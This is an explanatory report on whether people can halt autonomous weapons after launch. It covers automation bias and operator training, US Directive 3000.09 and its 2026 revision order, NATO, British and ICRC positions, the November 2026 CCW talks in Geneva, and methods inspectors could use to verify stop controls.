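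*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Neither philosophy is perfect, and each needs to be explained clearly and applied consistently. CSET also identifies users' misunderstanding of what a system can do as a significant contributor to harmful incidents, and recommends qualification standards for operators.

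To reduce distraction from chat, Cummings suggests software that holds back unimportant messages until the operator has time. She cites an experiment by Czerwinski and colleagues in which messages were less disruptive when delayed until a better moment. Messages relevant to the current task also disrupted people less than irrelevant ones. Such a filter might have helped the participants who kept chatting while a missile needed retargeting. But it could also delay a report that friendly troops have entered the target area, so any report that could stop an attack should bypass it. Cummings acknowledges that more automation can create new problems.

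Practice with deliberately injected faults gives operators experience with failures they rarely see in real use. Someone who supervises 20 attacks a day with a weapon that errs once in 1,000 attacks would encounter an error about every 50 days. Trainers can show her dozens in an afternoon. The faults have to vary, because Patriot crews who had rehearsed the incidents of 2003 could still make mistakes in situations they had not trained for.

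Trainers also need to tell operators how rare faults are in service. Suppose one attack in ten is wrong during an exercise, and a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 gets used to that rate. By the earlier formula, she would halt an attack whenever the evidence for a fault was stronger than about 0.18 to 1. Using this threshold in combat, she would catch 97 per cent of wrong attacks but also stop 44 per cent of correct ones. If one attack in 1,000 were wrong and each type of error lost as many lives as before, her false halts would lose about 890 lives per 10,000 attacks, and her catches would save 97.

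Reducing workload helps up to a point. Cummings found that performance fell as participants controlled more missiles, so giving each operator fewer weapons should leave more time to notice trouble. But she also points out that people with too little to do become bored and complacent and lose awareness. An operator watching a single munition circle for nine hours may miss the moment it turns towards the wrong target. Shorter shifts and a second task related to the mission may hold the operator's attention better than monitoring alone, as long as the second task doesn't become a distraction, as a chat window can.

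## Military policies and treaty drafts that require the ability to intervene

Armies usually follow general rules, rather than deciding for each weapon, on whether to fit a stop control and assign an alert supervisor to use it. Most rules on military autonomy require some form of human judgement, control or oversight, but few require that a person be able to stop a weapon after launch. Even the most detailed text, which is American, does not rule out munitions that nobody can stop once launched.

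### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines failure broadly, including operator error, software bugs, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. It defines "minimising" as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, since never firing would carry the lowest risk. The directive gives no figure for the acceptable level.

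A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Because either option is enough, a munition that switches itself off after an hour satisfies the clause even if it has no radio. The clause protects people from a weapon that strays or searches for too long, but not from one that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher within the permitted area and time.

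The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive mentioned only a time limit, and Scharre (2023) points out that the geographic limit is new. He also notes that testing once had to "ensure" such behaviour and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" in it, which he calls a softer requirement. The softer wording is also more realistic, because no test programme can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave.

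Operators must also have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", along with feedback on the system's status. The directive doesn't specify from what distance or at what stage deactivation has to work, so a switch on the launcher might be enough to comply.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them, "Governable", calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to a general requirement for intervention, because it covers systems already in use. But the principle applies only to AI capabilities, and an old-fashioned radar seeker may not contain any. It also doesn't specify whether a person or the machine itself disengages the system.

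The directive's fullest description of the safeguard is in its glossary, which defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements, including after a failure, before unacceptable damage occurs. A gun with a stop button does not meet this definition if a single burst would cause unacceptable damage and the gun finishes the burst before anyone can react. No clause requires a weapon to be operator-supervised, and the directive only makes approval easier for some weapons that are.

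### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the system is designed to stay within the commander's limits and that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming can fix a fleet between missions, but not a munition already in the air. The review criteria don't specifically cover whether anyone can reach the weapon after launch.

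Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, or when they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

A ship's crew can disable its gun by hand, but the supervisor of an uncrewed boat depends on a communications link and on software that responds to commands. Incidents with drone boats off California in 2025 showed that either can fail. A weapon that defends such a boat arguably needs closer review than a ship's gun, but the directive allows both to follow the same easier approval process.

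The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this option when it revised the policy. The waiver covers the review and its checklist but not the general design rules, so a weapon that skips review must still terminate the engagement or seek operator input when it exceeds its limits. However, no senior official outside the programme will have checked that it does. A legislative provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notice of waivers a requirement of American law.

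The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It would not have applied to the Fire Scout that strayed towards Washington, which was apparently unarmed.

### The clause on lost communications

Under the 2012 directive, if communications with an uncrewed platform degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on board was not to select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. This requirement is very close to the rule for loitering munitions that holds up best against the objection about jamming. The 2023 text drops the requirement and mentions degraded communications only in a list of things that can cause a failure.

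The practical effect may be smaller than it looks. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its communications link has an autonomous mode, so it no longer counts as semi-autonomous and would normally need senior review. Senior officials could approve such a drone under both versions. But engineers now have to infer from the definitions what used to be a plain instruction.

Even the directive's old wording left it unclear what an operator has "already chosen". The directive lets an operator select a specific group, such as a formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of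 more than 300 square kilometres. A swarm that searches this whole area for "the same" tanks, with no link to its operators, behaves much like a Harpy. The article calls for the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed the order that was meant to change the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have one it has not released.

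The memorandum requires all AI in national security to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition almost exactly matches McFarland's two conditions, information and the ability to act on it. But the memorandum sets no deadline for corrective action, and it covers everything from office software to missiles.

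The White House is more definite about who must not be able to intervene. No company or adversary may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes a way for an enemy to interfere and keeps a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war. It also rules out giving an emergency stop to the company engineers who know the software best. They can still warn the crew, as the Raytheon representative did in the Patriot anecdote, but they have to persuade military personnel to intervene.

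Other American documents from 2026 point towards fewer human approvals. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. According to the doctrine, systems in which a person initiates actions will give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the doctrine's forecast comes true, the stop control will matter more than it does now, because people monitoring a system will need a way to halt it when it malfunctions.

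Congress may put part of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The first phrase is already in the directive. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. A commander could meet this requirement through careful planning before launch, as Wood would prefer.

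### NATO, Britain and the Red Cross

NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, include governability, in wording close to that of the American principle. Allies should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it shows unintended behaviour. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for safeguards against failure and gives a similar ability as an example. Neither text is legally binding.

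Britain prefers the term "oversight". According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional debate, the standard in the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight". The wider British framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, but Australia did not join them. None of these phrases specifies whether a system needs a receiver for operator commands, and an officer who watches a screen without any controls is still exercising a form of oversight.

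In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and supervision that lets people intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. In November 2026, it again called for those bans and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported.

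| Text | Who can halt the weapon | When | Main exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, general clause | The weapon itself, or an operator it consults | When it can't keep within its limits | Mines and unarmed platforms; errors inside the limits |
| US directive, operator-supervised weapons | The operator | Before damage becomes unacceptable | Only weapons designed this way |
| US and NATO governability principles | Unstated | When the system shows unintended behaviour | Only AI |
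| 2023 Political Declaration | Unstated | When the system shows unintended behaviour | Voluntary; one safeguard among several |
| British policy | People exercising oversight | Unstated | Depends on context |
| ICRC proposal | Human supervisors | In time to make a difference | Not law; would ban some weapons outright |

Apart from the first row, the table deals mainly with malfunction. If a ceasefire begins while a weapon is working correctly, the weapon shows no "unintended behaviour", so the governability principles don't clearly require anyone to be able to stop it. The ICRC's wording covers both malfunction and situations like this one.

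### What Geneva decided in November 2026

States have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose mine protocol sets the failure limits for scattered mines. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles that call for risk assessment and mitigation when designing and deploying these weapons. The convention's expert group went further in its 2023 report, asking states, when necessary, to limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale and to train its operators. A commander can take all of these measures before launch.

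In September 2026 the group adopted another report. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as setting out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations. According to A News, the report left open whether the instrument should be legally binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy organisation Lex International, calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

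The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted it to order one year of treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for that deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a slower proposal, for a binding protocol by 2028, by Løvold's count.

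Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers. All 128 parties must agree to any decision, and Løvold traces how the text shrank over the week. By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At around two on Saturday morning, delegates had a draft mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

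The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument. In 2028 it is due to recommend a legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, and in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Russia and the United States, two of the largest military powers, stood against them, but accounts differ on how much each was to blame for the collapse. The Guardian's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, attributes it to Russian objections, while Løvold's headline also names the United States. A News says more cautiously that both reportedly opposed an immediate mandate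 for binding rules. Governments that see no need for a treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate.

A new instrument could settle whether the duty to cancel an attack obliges an army to buy weapons that a person can call off. Requiring an abort link would be a restriction in the ordinary sense. The mandate doesn't forbid the experts from including such a requirement, but it no longer has the phrase that would have pointed them towards it.

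Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as a possible forum. Such a treaty could set precise rules because no single opponent could block it. However, it would not bind Russia or the United States if they stayed out, and both make many of the weapons it would cover.

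### What an inspector would have to check

The CCW has no standing body of inspectors, and any future rule on intervention will be hard to verify from outside because the same drone may require approval to attack in one configuration and not in another. Taking a drone apart would show an inspector what it can do, but very little about how a unit uses it. Just Security's article gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, the company behind the software on the California boats. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

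For now, most inspectors will work for the military they inspect or for the same government, but their inspections can still be useful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The office that helps to teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of ten authorised posts. The three officials may not have known about monitoring because some of the projects were at an early stage, but their uncertainty is still a concern because the policy relies on noticing unintended behaviour.

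Proposals for better rules differ in what they would give an inspector to measure.

In a joint 2020 report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, SIPRI and the ICRC proposed combining limits on the weapon itself, controls on the environment where it operates, and human supervision with the ability to intervene. The limits on the weapon are the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can count its warheads or time how long its battery lasts. Controls on the environment exist mostly in orders and maps, which inspectors see only afterwards, if they see them at all.

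Verifying the ability to intervene requires a live test on weapons that the inspector picks at random. If the receiver for stop commands had failed in 5 per cent of an army's munitions, a sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had failed in only 1 per cent, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance. A bench test of the receiver is cheap, but it leaves out jamming, distance and the operator. To include the operator, the inspector would have to inject a fault and time how long the operator takes to halt the weapon. The test would have to be unannounced, because a crew that expected it would be more attentive than usual.

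In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Larry Lewis of the American research organisation CNA argued that the debate concentrates too much on the final decision to fire. People also shape an attack when they gather intelligence, plan it and approve the target, and they can still make mistakes when they fire. On this view, a rule should be based on whether the whole process protects civilians. The Kosovo crews' experience supports this view, since better information from the planners would have kept them from aiming at a church.

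An inspector would then have to count wrong attacks instead of testing switches. If an army claimed that a new procedure had cut its rate from two wrong attacks per thousand to one, she would need records of about 23,500 attacks under each procedure to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of confirming it. She would also need to know which attacks were wrong. NATO's critics and defenders gave figures that differed severalfold for how many of its attacks in 1999 had harmed civilians. Counting outcomes is worth doing for its own sake, but it would reveal a rare catastrophic failure only after it had happened.

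Blanchard and colleagues would regulate a weapon by comparing its overall risk with agreed thresholds. An abort link lowers the estimated risk, so a manufacturer has a reason to claim that the link is highly effective. Suppose the limit is one wrong attack per thousand. A munition picks a wrong target five times per thousand, and its maker says that operators abort 90 per cent of those attacks. That would leave 0.5 wrong attacks per thousand, within the limit. If jamming cuts the link in half of all attacks, operators abort only 45 per cent of the wrong ones, and the rate rises to 2.75 per thousand, well above the limit.

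The inspector's main job under this scheme is to question assumptions by asking where the 90 per cent figure came from, who was at the controls and whether anyone was jamming the link. The scheme makes those questions unavoidable, which is a strength, but the people who want the weapon approved hold the data needed to answer them.

*Hands on the Trigger*, a proposal from April 2026, would set a minimum time for the human decision, with exclusions. Close defence against missiles is the obvious candidate for an exclusion, because a ship could be lost while its operator waited. Compliance is unusually easy to measure. If the delay is built into the firing circuit, an inspector can time it with a stopwatch. She can also check how many attacks were approved. If the minimum were 20 seconds and operators considered one target at a time, each could approve at most 180 attacks an hour, so two operators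 who approved 400 between them in an hour must have rushed at least 40.

The rule can make an operator wait but can't ensure that they think about the decision. An operator could look out of the window for 20 seconds and then press the button. The rule also covers only the decision before the shot, so a weapon could comply fully and still be impossible to recall for the next nine hours. Exclusions create another problem because someone has to establish which mode a gun was in at the time, and a military could claim after any accident that its gun was in defensive mode.

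Tamper-evident records would help with most of these problems. The control station would log when the weapon reported a target, what the operator saw and which commands she sent. The military would immediately give an outside body a short mathematical fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing about its contents. If investigators later obtained the log, they could detect any alteration because the fingerprint would no longer match. Securing the original Grdelica cockpit video this way would have prevented the dispute over its speed. A fingerprint can't prove that the log was truthful when it was made, and a military could refuse to hand the log over, though investigators could learn something from a refusal.

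Secrecy remains the most serious obstacle to testing the stop control itself. A meaningful standard would require, for example, that an operator be able to halt the weapon within ten seconds, at its full range, against jamming of a stated strength. An army that published its results would reveal to its enemy how much jamming it takes to cut the link. Allies might share results with each other, and a national auditor with security clearance could check them in private and publish only a pass or a fail. Rivals would have to trust the verdict or settle for limits they can see for themselves, such as how many warheads a weapon carries.
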